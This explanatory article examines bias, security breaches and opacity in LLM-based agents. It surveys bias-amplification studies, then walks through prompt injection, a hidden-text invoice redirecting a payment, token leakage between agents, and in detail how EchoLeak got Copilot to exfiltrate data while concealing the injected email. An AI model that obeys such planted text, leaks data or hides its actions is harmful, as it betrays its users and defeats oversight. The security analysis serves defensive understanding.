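# Bias, security breaches and opacity in autonomous AI agents, and how they interact in deployed workflows

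## What are bias, security breaches and opacity in an AI agent, and why count them separately?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most agents now run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent can send an email, change a database record or make a payment, while a chatbot that only answers questions produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Similar programs have existed for decades, and the first ones followed simple hand-written rules. Agents that run on language models spread from late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a way for its models to call outside software. Businesses use these agents mainly for programming and customer support.

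Bias, security breaches and opacity are separate problems, though people who write about the dangers of AI agents name them together so often that they can look like one. An agent is biased if it treats groups of people unfairly. A security breach occurs when someone breaks into the agent or when it discloses something it should not. An agent is opaque if the people in charge cannot find out what it did or why. We count these problems separately because a system can have any one of them without the other two.

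### How an agent works

*AI agents* (2025), a white paper from IBM's AI Ethics Board, defines an agent broadly as software that can both choose actions in pursuit of set goals and carry them out, which includes older rule-based programs. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of IBM developers, defines an agent more narrowly as a product with a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model), access to tools, and the autonomy to take several steps towards a goal on a user's behalf. Current arguments about risk mostly concern this narrower kind.

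Suppose an employer uses such a system for the first stage of hiring. It collects applications from a mailbox, summarises each one, scores the summaries against the job description and books interviews with the highest scorers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, distinguishes four components of an agent: the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. In the hiring case, the tools are the mailbox, the applicant database and the recruiters' calendar. The instructions describe the task and its limits, such as looking for five years' experience and never promising a salary. The memory holds information kept from one task to the next, such as notes on earlier candidates.

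The model can only produce text. Surrounding software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. It sends the model the instructions and relevant material, and the model returns a request, such as to open application 214. The software checks whether the agent has permission, opens the file and sends the contents back to the model, which returns its next request. This repeats until the task is finished. Permissions limit what a faulty or manipulated agent can do. An agent that can read only the applications for one vacancy can expose only those, while one running under a recruiter's own account can expose everything the recruiter can open. The same software may also keep a trace, a stored record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, messages and outputs, though only some employers will switch this on.

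A workflow is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. One agent may perform all the steps, or several may divide them, with or without people in between. Some workflows branch and send each input to a specialist; in others, one agent drafts and another criticises. The hiring workflow is a plain chain, so the scoring step receives only the summary, not the application, and the score will not reflect any qualification the summary omits.

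Autonomy is how much an agent does between the points at which a person steps in. The employer could have a recruiter read every summary and confirm every score, or let the workflow reject four in five applicants and send out invitations overnight, so that the recruiter first meets the candidates at interview. The employer chooses between these arrangements, and the model and tools may be identical in both.

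### Three definitions

A system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that its task does not justify. A hiring system that misreads one CV in fifty at random makes errors but is not biased. If it marks down applicants for a nursing post who lack a nursing licence, it will favour some groups over others, but the task justifies the difference. Much of the dispute about bias concerns cases where the justification is less clear, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, which falls hardest on people who left work to raise children.

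*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), separates unequal treatment from unequal performance. The hiring workflow could show either. Treatment would be unequal if the scorer rated equal CVs lower when the name sounds foreign. Performance would be unequal if the summariser lost more detail from CVs by people writing in a second language, and even an unbiased scorer would then receive worse summaries of those applicants. "Automation bias" is a different problem, people's tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably before. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), names it as a concern.

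A security breach is any access, disclosure or action that the system's owner did not authorise. An outsider can cause one, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An applicant could hide a line in a CV instructing the scorer to award full marks. An insider can also cause a breach, as can the agent itself without any attacker, for example if the booking step attaches the ranked list of all candidates to one candidate's invitation. This definition is wider than everyday usage, which tends to keep "breach" for stolen data, and Slattery and colleagues put leaks of personal information and exploitable vulnerabilities under separate headings. The wide definition suits agents because they can cause harm by acting. If an agent deletes an applicant database without authority, the employer suffers as much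 of a loss as if a thief had copied it.

Opacity means that the people responsible for an agent's actions, or affected by them, cannot find out what the agent did or why. A record of what it did may not explain why. For example, a complete trace would show that the scorer gave application 214 three points out of ten, when it did so, and which text it used, but not necessarily which features of the text led to the score. The model can write an explanation, but that explanation may differ from what produced the score.

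IBM's online risk catalogue has two entries on opacity. *Lack of AI agent transparency* concerns missing documentation of an agent's design, development and evaluation, which companies may withhold to protect trade secrets. *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* concerns individual actions whose explanations or records are imprecise or unobtainable. Opacity also depends on who is asking. The vendor's engineers may hold full logs of the hiring workflow while the employer sees only scores and the applicant only a rejection.

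### Each risk without the others

An agent can be secure, thoroughly logged and discriminatory. Suppose the hiring workflow stores every summary and score, no outsider gets in and no file ends up in the wrong place, but the scorer rates older applicants two points lower than younger ones with the same record. Access controls and logs would not prevent this, though an auditor who checked the logs could demonstrate it.

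If the scores are fair but the ranked list goes to the wrong person, the workflow would still pass any fairness test, and the leak would hurt applicants of every group equally. If the employer keeps no logs and the vendor discloses nothing, the workflow might still happen to pick the people careful recruiters would have picked. In that case nobody would have been harmed, but there would be no way to prove it.

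Counting the three risks separately matters because each requires different evidence. Establishing bias usually requires comparing groups, while a single misdirected file is enough to establish a breach. To test for opacity, an investigator would try to reconstruct a decision from the available records. An employer's announcement that its hiring agent has "passed review" is therefore not very informative unless it also says what the reviewers tested.

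Counting the risks separately also makes it possible to ask whether one leads to another. The hidden line in the CV is a security breach that changes a score. It also makes the system biased only if scores then differ systematically between groups, and one cheating applicant does not cause such a difference.

### Why opacity differs in kind

Bias and breaches harm people directly, as when someone loses a job offer or a stranger obtains their address. Opacity mostly harms people by hiding these injuries or preventing anyone from remedying them. Slattery and colleagues describe its consequences as mistrust, difficulty enforcing standards or holding anyone accountable, and the inability to identify and correct errors. Apart from mistrust, each of these matters mainly when something else has gone wrong. IBM's entry on untraceable actions adds that wrong explanations may lead people to trust a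 system too much, which is also dangerous only if the system is less trustworthy than they believe.

Khoo and colleagues' framework treats opacity differently from bias and security breaches. It lists biased decisions and data breaches as "hazards", the impacts that follow when a system fails. It lists monitoring and traceability as design features, along with the system's architecture and access controls, so a missing log is a place where risk can start. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI also does not list opacity as a harm. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the five harms it names are that an agent may make mistakes, exceed its authority, treat people unfairly, expose data or disrupt the systems it is connected to.

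IBM's white paper lists "opaqueness" as a general characteristic of agents, along with open-endedness, complexity and irreversible actions, and lists lack of transparency again in its table of risks. Treating opacity as a risk is reasonable, because a rejected applicant who cannot learn the reason cannot correct a mistaken record or contest the decision, and has arguably lost something even if the rejection was right. This argument is strong when an agent judges people, but weak for an agent that tidies meeting-room bookings, which wrongs nobody by keeping no log. A biased and opaque hiring system should therefore not be counted as having done two injuries of the same sort, since it may have done only one, which its opacity makes hard to see.

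### A common selection, not an agreed standard

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from IBM, includes all three risks. The first version, released in March 2025, had no category for agents. By July, Bagehorn and colleagues had added one with 22 entries, which Lee and colleagues reprint in an appendix. The entries include "discriminatory actions", in which an agent's decisions give one group an unfair advantage over another; attacks on an agent's external resources (the tools, databases and other agents it relies on); and lack of transparency.

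The Atlas does not single out these three risks, however. By a rough count, two of its 22 entries concern bias, five concern security breaches and two concern opacity. The other thirteen include mistakes in calling tools, misaligned actions (those that conflict with human values or policies), unclear responsibility, and effects on jobs and the environment.

The MIT repository is much larger. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Bias, breaches and opacity fall into three different domains. Discrimination is grouped with toxic content, security with privacy, and lack of transparency with system failures and limitations, a domain that also includes AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones. The frameworks covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of one to 20. Partial lists are normal in this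 field, though a list of three is short.

*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to grouping bias, security breaches and opacity together. It sorts the issues under three acronyms, and the second, BAD, stands for biases, accountability and dangers. The match is loose, because "dangers" covers far more than breaches, and accountability means that someone answers for what happened, which an organisation can lack even when its records are perfect.

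Lists of AI risks vary with their purpose. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) work for an auditing firm and want categories that an auditor can test. Their *Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has ten top-level categories, including one each for bias, security, transparency and agentic AI. Cybersecurity agencies start from the defence of networks. The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and four other national agencies. It groups risks under five headings, none of which is bias. The Singapore framework is addressed to organisations that deploy agents, and its examples of biased action include hiring decisions, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

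| List | Bias | Security breach | Opacity | Examples of what else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagehorn and colleagues, agent entries | Discriminatory actions; introducing data bias | Attacks on resources; unauthorised use; exploiting trust boundaries; sharing confidential information with users or with tools | Lack of transparency; untraceable actions | Misaligned actions, redundant actions, job losses |
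| Slattery and colleagues | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance | Privacy compromise; security vulnerabilities | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Misinformation, multi-agent risks, AI welfare |
| Donta and colleagues, BAD group | Biases | Part of "dangers" | Overlaps with accountability | Wider safety issues |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Bias and fairness | Security and misuse; privacy and confidentiality | Transparency and explainability | Reliability, environmental impact |
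| Singapore's framework, as in Mondaq | Biased or unfair actions | Unauthorised actions; data breaches | Not a listed harm | Erroneous actions, disruption to connected systems |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No heading of its own | Privilege risks, among others | Overlaps with accountability risks | Behaviour risks, structural risks |

Some risks outside bias, security breaches and opacity are directly related to them. Lee and colleagues found that developers worried about three things the Atlas does not fully capture: agents that violate the policies set for them, delays that accumulate, and compounding errors, where a mistake at one step carries into the next. In a hiring workflow, a compounding error may well be a biased one. Many lists of risks also count misaligned goals and loss of control separately, but an agent that pursues a goal its owner never set may commit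 a security breach along the way.

None of these lists measures how the risks affect one another. The cybersecurity agencies assert that privilege escalation (an agent or intruder gaining more access than it should have), emergent behaviour, structural dependencies and accountability gaps "can interact in unpredictable ways", in a passage of their conclusion quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Slattery and colleagues say their repository could not capture interactions between risks, or their likelihood or severity. Evidence of interaction has to come from experiments and from cases of co-occurrence, in which two or more of the risks materialise in the same system and the same event. If an employer's scorer discriminates in March and its payroll system leaks in June, those separate problems don't show whether one risk contributes to the other.

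## How does acting autonomously make bias worse?

A language model can be biased even without tools, but autonomy can make the bias worse in four ways: a biased output may take effect before anyone reviews it; the agent makes many small choices that nobody audits; one agent's output becomes the next agent's evidence; and an agent with a memory can carry a judgment about someone into later tasks. Researchers have studied all four, mostly in simulations. In some experiments on groups of agents, bias grows as the agents confer, but in others it usually shrinks a little.

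### Decisions that take effect without review

Suppose the scorer in the hiring workflow gives older applicants two points too few. A recruiter who confirms each score will correct some of those mistakes. If the workflow sends out rejections overnight, the score alone determines who is rejected, and autonomy adds the harm that the recruiter would have prevented. That added harm could be small, since a recruiter who sees one applicant at a time has nothing to compare the score with.

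An employer might try to make up for the lost review by questioning the model about different groups before using it. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, found that such questions can miss much of a model's bias. They tested six models, chiefly OpenAI's then-current GPT-4o, in four scenarios. For each group in each scenario, the model wrote 100 personas with a name, a background and a personality. It then played each persona and chose whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a rival candidate, or train as an astronaut rather than a plumber. Grouping the personas by gender, race or political ideology in each scenario gave 12 cases. For comparison, the researchers told the model that somebody had made a particular choice and asked which group that person most likely belonged to, allowing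 "unknown" as an answer.

The demographic parity difference measures disparity as the highest rate at which any group makes a given choice minus the lowest. It runs from 0, when all groups make the choice at the same rate, to 1. In the protest scenario, one of the 100 Asian personas joined and all 100 Black personas did, so the difference was 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99. When GPT-4o played personas, it showed statistically significant disparities in 11 of the 12 cases, with a mean difference of 0.549 across all 12. When it was questioned directly, it showed a significant disparity in one case, and the mean difference was 0.083.

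The contrast is harder to interpret than it looks because the researchers left "unknown" answers out of the calculation, so a model that declines to guess scores zero. The 0.083 average comes almost entirely from one of twelve cases, in which GPT-4o named liberals all 500 times. The other eleven scored at or near zero. More importantly, the experiment measured how GPT-4o portrays members of a group, not how it treats them. The researchers gave the agents their group identities, and no agent judged anyone else. A model that writes stereotyped characters might still score job applications evenly, and a test of one hiring system found no difference by applicants' names.

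The disparities also depended on how the personas were generated. For the flood scenario, the researchers asked the model to describe how likely each person would be to evacuate, which made it easy for stereotypes to enter the personas. Without that request, GPT-4o's decisions about the flood showed no significant disparity by gender or race. The bias seems to have arisen when the model wrote the descriptions, then carried over into its decisions. A workflow that profiles people in one step and acts on the profiles in the next could become biased in the same way.

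Li, Shirado and Das also compared four generations of OpenAI models. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, significant disparities under direct questioning fell from 12 cases to one, while those in the personas' choices rose from two to 11. GPT-3 mostly gave the same answer whatever the persona, which left little room for stereotyping, so the rise does not mean that training made the models more prejudiced.

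### Small choices that nobody audits

On the way to a decision, an agent makes many smaller choices that nobody explicitly asked it to make, such as which records to search, whom to contact first, whether to phone or write, and what to leave out of a summary. Regulators mostly don't examine these choices. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools focus on specified uses such as employment and education. Neither law would obviously cover a travel agent that books a two-stop flight because it has guessed that the customer cannot afford a direct one.

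Searching is one such choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "retrieval bias" when an agent answers from whatever its search ranks highly, which tends to be recent, well-documented material in a widely used language. Someone who asks in Santali, a language of eastern India, about a benefit scheme may get an answer based on an English circular, or no answer. A fairness test of the model would not detect this gap, because it is in the documents.

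Alexander and colleagues searched for bias in everyday choices. They took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, an official study of how people spend their days, and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, and 20 personas from each group chose between them. The researchers kept 506 cases with a significant disparity, which covered all 17 of the survey's domains, from childcare to government services.

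Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian personas. In almost half of the cases, all 20 personas of at least one group made the same choice. Most of these choices look harmless individually, but an agent that assumed a Native American user preferred informal contact might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the user would then have fewer records to support a refund claim or a complaint.

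The 506 cases are weak evidence of how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. When a scenario produced no disparity, GPT-5.4 could write up to three more, and the significance threshold stayed at 5%. With four tries, nearly one pairing in five could pass by luck even if the model treated all groups alike. But 63% of the pairings passed, so luck cannot explain most of the cases. When the researchers reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' relative order reappeared in 93% and 94% of them, respectively. Both models used the same personas as GPT-5.4, so any stereotype in the descriptions carried over. These agents also played members of a group rather than serving them. A deployed assistant such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots may have to infer who its user is, and this experiment does not show how often it would act on that inference.

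In the second half of the study, the researchers showed 500 US adults pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review, collecting 8,010 choices. When several participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they held, such as that men are less involved with children. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary persona made the same choice. A reviewer who shares the assumption behind an agent's action will probably not flag it.

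### One agent's output becomes the next agent's evidence

In the hiring workflow, the summariser might write that an applicant who took parental leave has "limited recent experience". The scorer works only from the summary, so it cannot check the phrase. If it gives the applicant a low score and a reason, the agent that ranks the candidates has two documents that count against the applicant, though both rest on the summariser's single judgment.

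In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested whether passing judgments along like this amplifies bias when nobody is attacking the system. They adapted 70 scenarios from Anthropic's discrimination test, each about a decision such as who should receive a kidney, a visa or a job. Each scenario has three candidates of different age, gender and race, for a total of 210 profiles. The first agent gives each candidate a probability, with the three adding up to 1, and writes a reason. The next agent receives the scenario and the earlier reasoning and does the same. The researchers used eight models, though most tests used only one at a time.

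They measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it describes how unevenly an agent spreads its probability. It is 0 if each candidate gets a third, and it rises as one candidate gets more. The printed formula is

G = [Σ (2l − k − 1) · p(l)] / (k − 1), summed over l = 1 to k,

where k is the number of options and p(1) to p(k) are the probabilities from smallest to largest. With three options, this reduces to the largest probability minus the smallest. Take an agent that answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, followed by one that answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. By the formula, G rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Li, Gao and Wang give 0.267 and 0.400 for the same answers, because their worked calculation divides by k instead of k − 1. The inconsistency does not affect their comparisons, which use ratios: G grows by a factor of 1.5 either way.

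The amplification factor for one step, α, is the average G at that step over all 70 scenarios, divided by the average at the step before. The total factor, β, divides by the first agent's average instead. Above 1, the preference has become sharper. The simplest test put four identical agents in a row:

| Model | First agent, average G | Fourth agent, average G | Total factor β |
|---|---|---|---|
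| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

Bias fell in Gemini-1.5-pro, although Li, Gao and Wang describe the amplification as consistent. In GPT-4o-mini it grew unevenly. It was multiplied by 1.45, 0.99 and 1.15 at successive steps, so most of the increase came with the second agent. On average, the model's most favoured candidate began about 10 percentage points ahead of its least favoured and ended 16 ahead, or 15 and 24 if the published figures use the other divisor.

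The researchers also tested three other layouts, which placed agents with different professions between an opening judge and a closing summariser, sometimes working in parallel and sometimes reading one another's output. With all eight models, the closing agent had a sharper preference than the opening one in every layout. The size of the increase varied a good deal. In the most densely connected layout, GPT-4o's average G more than doubled, from 0.065 to 0.140, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 0.259 to 0.279. Longer systems sharpened preferences further. With four of these densely connected units end to end, GLM-4v's G rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

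Mixing models did not solve the problem. A system that combined DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini reached a total factor of 1.44, compared with 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, warns that a company using one provider's models at every layer may compound their shared tendencies, but cites this result as a reason not to treat mixing providers as a proven fix.

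In a chain of judge, analyst, reflector and summariser agents, the reflector evaluated the earlier analyses. It lowered average G for six of the eight models, in some cases barely, but every chain ended with a higher G than it began with. With DeepSeek-V3, G rose from 0.116 to 0.147, fell to 0.091 at the reflector and returned to 0.148 at the summariser. The summariser could still read the reasoning that the reflector had criticised, which may explain the rebound. In a separate comparison, bias grew more when each agent saw all the earlier opinions than when it saw only the last one.

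The researchers also added a sentence to one visa scenario: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Without it, a Gemini model gave applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With it, the first agent answered 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next three all answered 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sentence is a generalisation about age, although Li, Gao and Wang call it neutral, and their instructions told the agents to consider age. In its stated reasoning, the first agent cited that instruction and added that the law forbids such discrimination in real visa decisions. By the printed formula, G rose from 0.1 to 0.5 at the first agent and then only to 0.6, so most of the change came from the sentence rather than the chain of agents. This is only one scenario, but it illustrates how a document an agent happens to retrieve could tilt a decision without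 anyone intending it.

### A sharper preference is not always discrimination

The Gini coefficient does not depend on who the candidates are. If a chain of agents strengthened a preference for a woman in one scenario and for a man in the next, the average coefficient would rise even though neither sex was disadvantaged overall. Agents may simply form firmer preferences when they consider a question several times, which an employer would want if one candidate were better.

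The task may also justify some preferences. In the kidney scenario, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favoured the youngest because younger patients usually live longer after a transplant. People disagree about whether that is fair. Li, Gao and Wang count it as bias because it departs from equal thirds. Their prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which a sensible employer would not do.

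Across the 70 scenarios, the last agent in the DeepSeek-V3 chain tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. But this analysis covers only final choices, so the first agent may already have had the same bias. All eight models in the main tests date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: agents that read one another's reasoning often become more confident in an early preference that had little basis, whether or not it is a prejudice.

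### Studies that compare results between groups

A more direct test uses questions with known answers and compares the results for men and women. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, did this for two financial tasks: predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and whether a German bank customer is a high credit risk. They built 20 systems, each with three different models from a pool of ten that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents, which were not told to favour either sex, discussed each person until they agreed, for up to five rounds.

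The discussion usually reduced bias slightly on most measures. At the median, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank by 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. The exception was precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, where the median gap grew by 6% and 10%. But a few systems became much more biased. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit, and in the worst 1%, the precision gap on income grew to about ten times its original size.

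Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a multi-agent system's bias from the bias of its members. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 alone, but the gap grew to 0.133 or 0.136 when they worked together, depending on how they communicated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, the gap shrank from 0.095, 0.108 and 0.109 alone to 0.092 or 0.077 together.

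The extreme figures warrant some caution. The researchers compared each system with each of its members, so a system with a gap of 0.099 counts as both 24% worse than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.080) and 37% better than Grok 4 (0.158). When the starting gap is close to zero, even a small change becomes a large percentage. The income test also covered only 488 people, so a rise of two percentage points can come from a handful of different answers. Even so, a lender should not rely on the median, because the particular system it runs might be among the bad ones.

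Agents can also correct each other. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents negotiated over three rounds how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent drew on texts about an ethical framework, such as egalitarianism. The other had no such guidance or was told to put certain groups ahead of clinical need. Their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. When the partner was biased, the guided agent reduced that bias but did not eliminate it. The agents ran on two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The set-up also required an agent that argued from a standard of fairness, which an ordinary chain of summariser and scorer lacks.

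The studies may disagree because only some of their tasks gave a later agent a standard to check earlier judgments against. The credit and income tasks had a right answer and the hospital negotiation had a stated standard, but the kidney and visa scenarios had neither. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. When they deliberately instructed an agent to favour one sex, adding a conventional statistical predictor and a judging agent greatly reduced the effect. However, none of these studies isolated the effect of having a standard. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports a skewed consensus in debates over investment recommendations, so the problem isn't confined to judgments about people.

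### Memory carries a judgment forward

An agent that keeps notes can repeat a mistake long after the task that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "memory bias". The agent infers once that someone is "likely low income" and brings the inference into every later interaction. The person will find the inference hard to correct because it never appeared in an official record they could ask to see.

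Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias builds up in this way in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. They put six models, each with three different memory systems, through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. The user asked exam-style questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced aside, such as one blaming a setback at work on some group. Every 20 exchanges, the agent rated people who differed only in a demographic attribute, using scenarios from a set of 3,776 about matters such as pay and creditworthiness. The researchers then took the standard deviation of the groups' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, which for two groups is half the gap between them.

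Results varied by model and memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure rose by 5.65 points after 80 exchanges with one memory system, and by 2.31 and 1.72 with the other two. For two groups, a 5.65-point rise would mean a gap about 11 points wider. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed nearly flat. Ma and colleagues describe closed commercial models in general as stable, but Claude Haiku 3 rose by 2.43 points with the memory system that produced the 2.31-point rise in DeepSeek-V3.1. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, also showed little increase, perhaps because it makes less use of what is in its context.

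When prejudiced remarks concerned only one attribute, disparities on a different attribute increased in 70% of pairings, compared with about half expected by chance. For example, remarks that linked poverty with unreliability often accompanied lower ratings for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, tended to reduce other disparities.

The prejudice in this experiment came from the user, so the result shows that memory can retain and extend a bias someone else expresses. It does not show that an agent's own first mistake about a person will grow. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) comes closer to that case, reporting that stored information about a user shifted models' emotional reasoning in favour of privileged personas. Memory can also pass a preference between agents that never exchange a message. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an evaluator that over-rewarded long or authoritative-sounding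 answers scored one agent's work, and under some conditions the preference reached a second agent that drew on the stored examples. The experiment did not test preferences about groups of people.

Ma and colleagues slowed the build-up by having a separate model label suspect memories before the agent used them. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the labeller, the increase was 2.55 points instead of 5.65. With Llama-3.2-3B it was slightly larger, at 6.25 points, so a labeller that fails to recognise a prejudice does not protect against it.

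## How does acting autonomously make security breaches worse?

Autonomy makes security breaches worse because an agent needs access to other systems to do its work, and often nobody checks a harmful step before the agent takes it. The same trick that may get a chatbot to produce misleading text can make an agent run unauthorised code, leak data or do something irreversible, as the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

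An agent is harder to secure than a chatbot for four reasons. First, both receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two, but an agent usually reads much more material written by strangers. Second, an agent can act using credentials it holds, such as passwords and access tokens. Third, it may keep notes between tasks, so text planted by an attacker can have an effect long after the agent read it. Fourth, other agents may act on its messages without checking them.

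*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant was still giving wrong answers weeks later. It also describes how an attacker could register a fake agent in a multi-agent system by copying a real agent's description. Other agents would then send the fake agent messages meant for the real one.

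### Prompt injection, step by step

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction to the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants it in an email, web page or file that the agent will read, so the attacker needs no access to the agent.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. An attacker emails an invoice that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send the outstanding balance to a new bank account. When the agent opens the invoice, its software adds the text to the model's input, next to the company's own instructions. The model bases its next request on all of this text, and if the planted instruction has enough influence, it requests a payment to the new account. The software confirms that the agent is allowed to make payments and sends the money, so the attacker gets it without stealing a password or finding a bug.

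Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody can separate the two as strictly for a language model, because both are written in ordinary language. A filter can look for suspicious phrases instead. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who adapt their wording often get past filters that use a model, and that filters with fixed rules are hard to extend to new cases. Legitimate invoices also contain payment instructions, so a strict filter would block real work.

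The planted material may be data rather than an instruction, a category Kim and colleagues list separately as "malicious data injection". An example would be a false account number in the field where the agent expects a real one. A filter that looks for commands would not flag it.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for the target of this kind of trick, a program with authority that the person tricking it lacks. In the standard example, a shared program has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the program to save its output under the billing file's name, and the program overwrites the file.

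The usual remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request as well as those of the program. This is harder with an agent because a request from the model has no clear author. It may result from a combination of the company's instructions, a supplier's invoice and text hidden by an attacker.

Agents that delegate work can also leak their access to other agents. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where companies store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker who could never have reached the assistant then asks the second agent to make a private code repository public, which the token allows it to do.

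### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's Office programs, can read the emails and files of the employee using it. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Security publicly described the attack.

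*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker's email contained instructions worded as a request to the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with confidential information. Following the email's instructions, Copilot wrote the confidential information into a web address that belonged to the attacker and included the address in its answer.

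The data still had to leave the company. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites, but not links written with the address on a separate line. An employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers had Copilot use the address for an image instead, which a browser tries to load automatically. Microsoft's settings blocked images from unapproved sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages. The researchers routed the address through that service, which delivered the data to their server. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

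The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched, according to *EchoLeak*, a page by its discoverers at Aim Labs. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores reflect what an attacker could do, and nobody has documented harm to a customer. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes the attack as a controlled research demonstration with no known exploitation. Both accounts rely on Microsoft's own statement.

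Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair only in the sense that Copilot was a widely used product. EchoLeak is also commonly described as "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to open a link, though they did have to use Copilot. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributed all of these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. If a developer removes any one of the three, this kind of theft fails, although an attacker might still get an agent to delete or change something.

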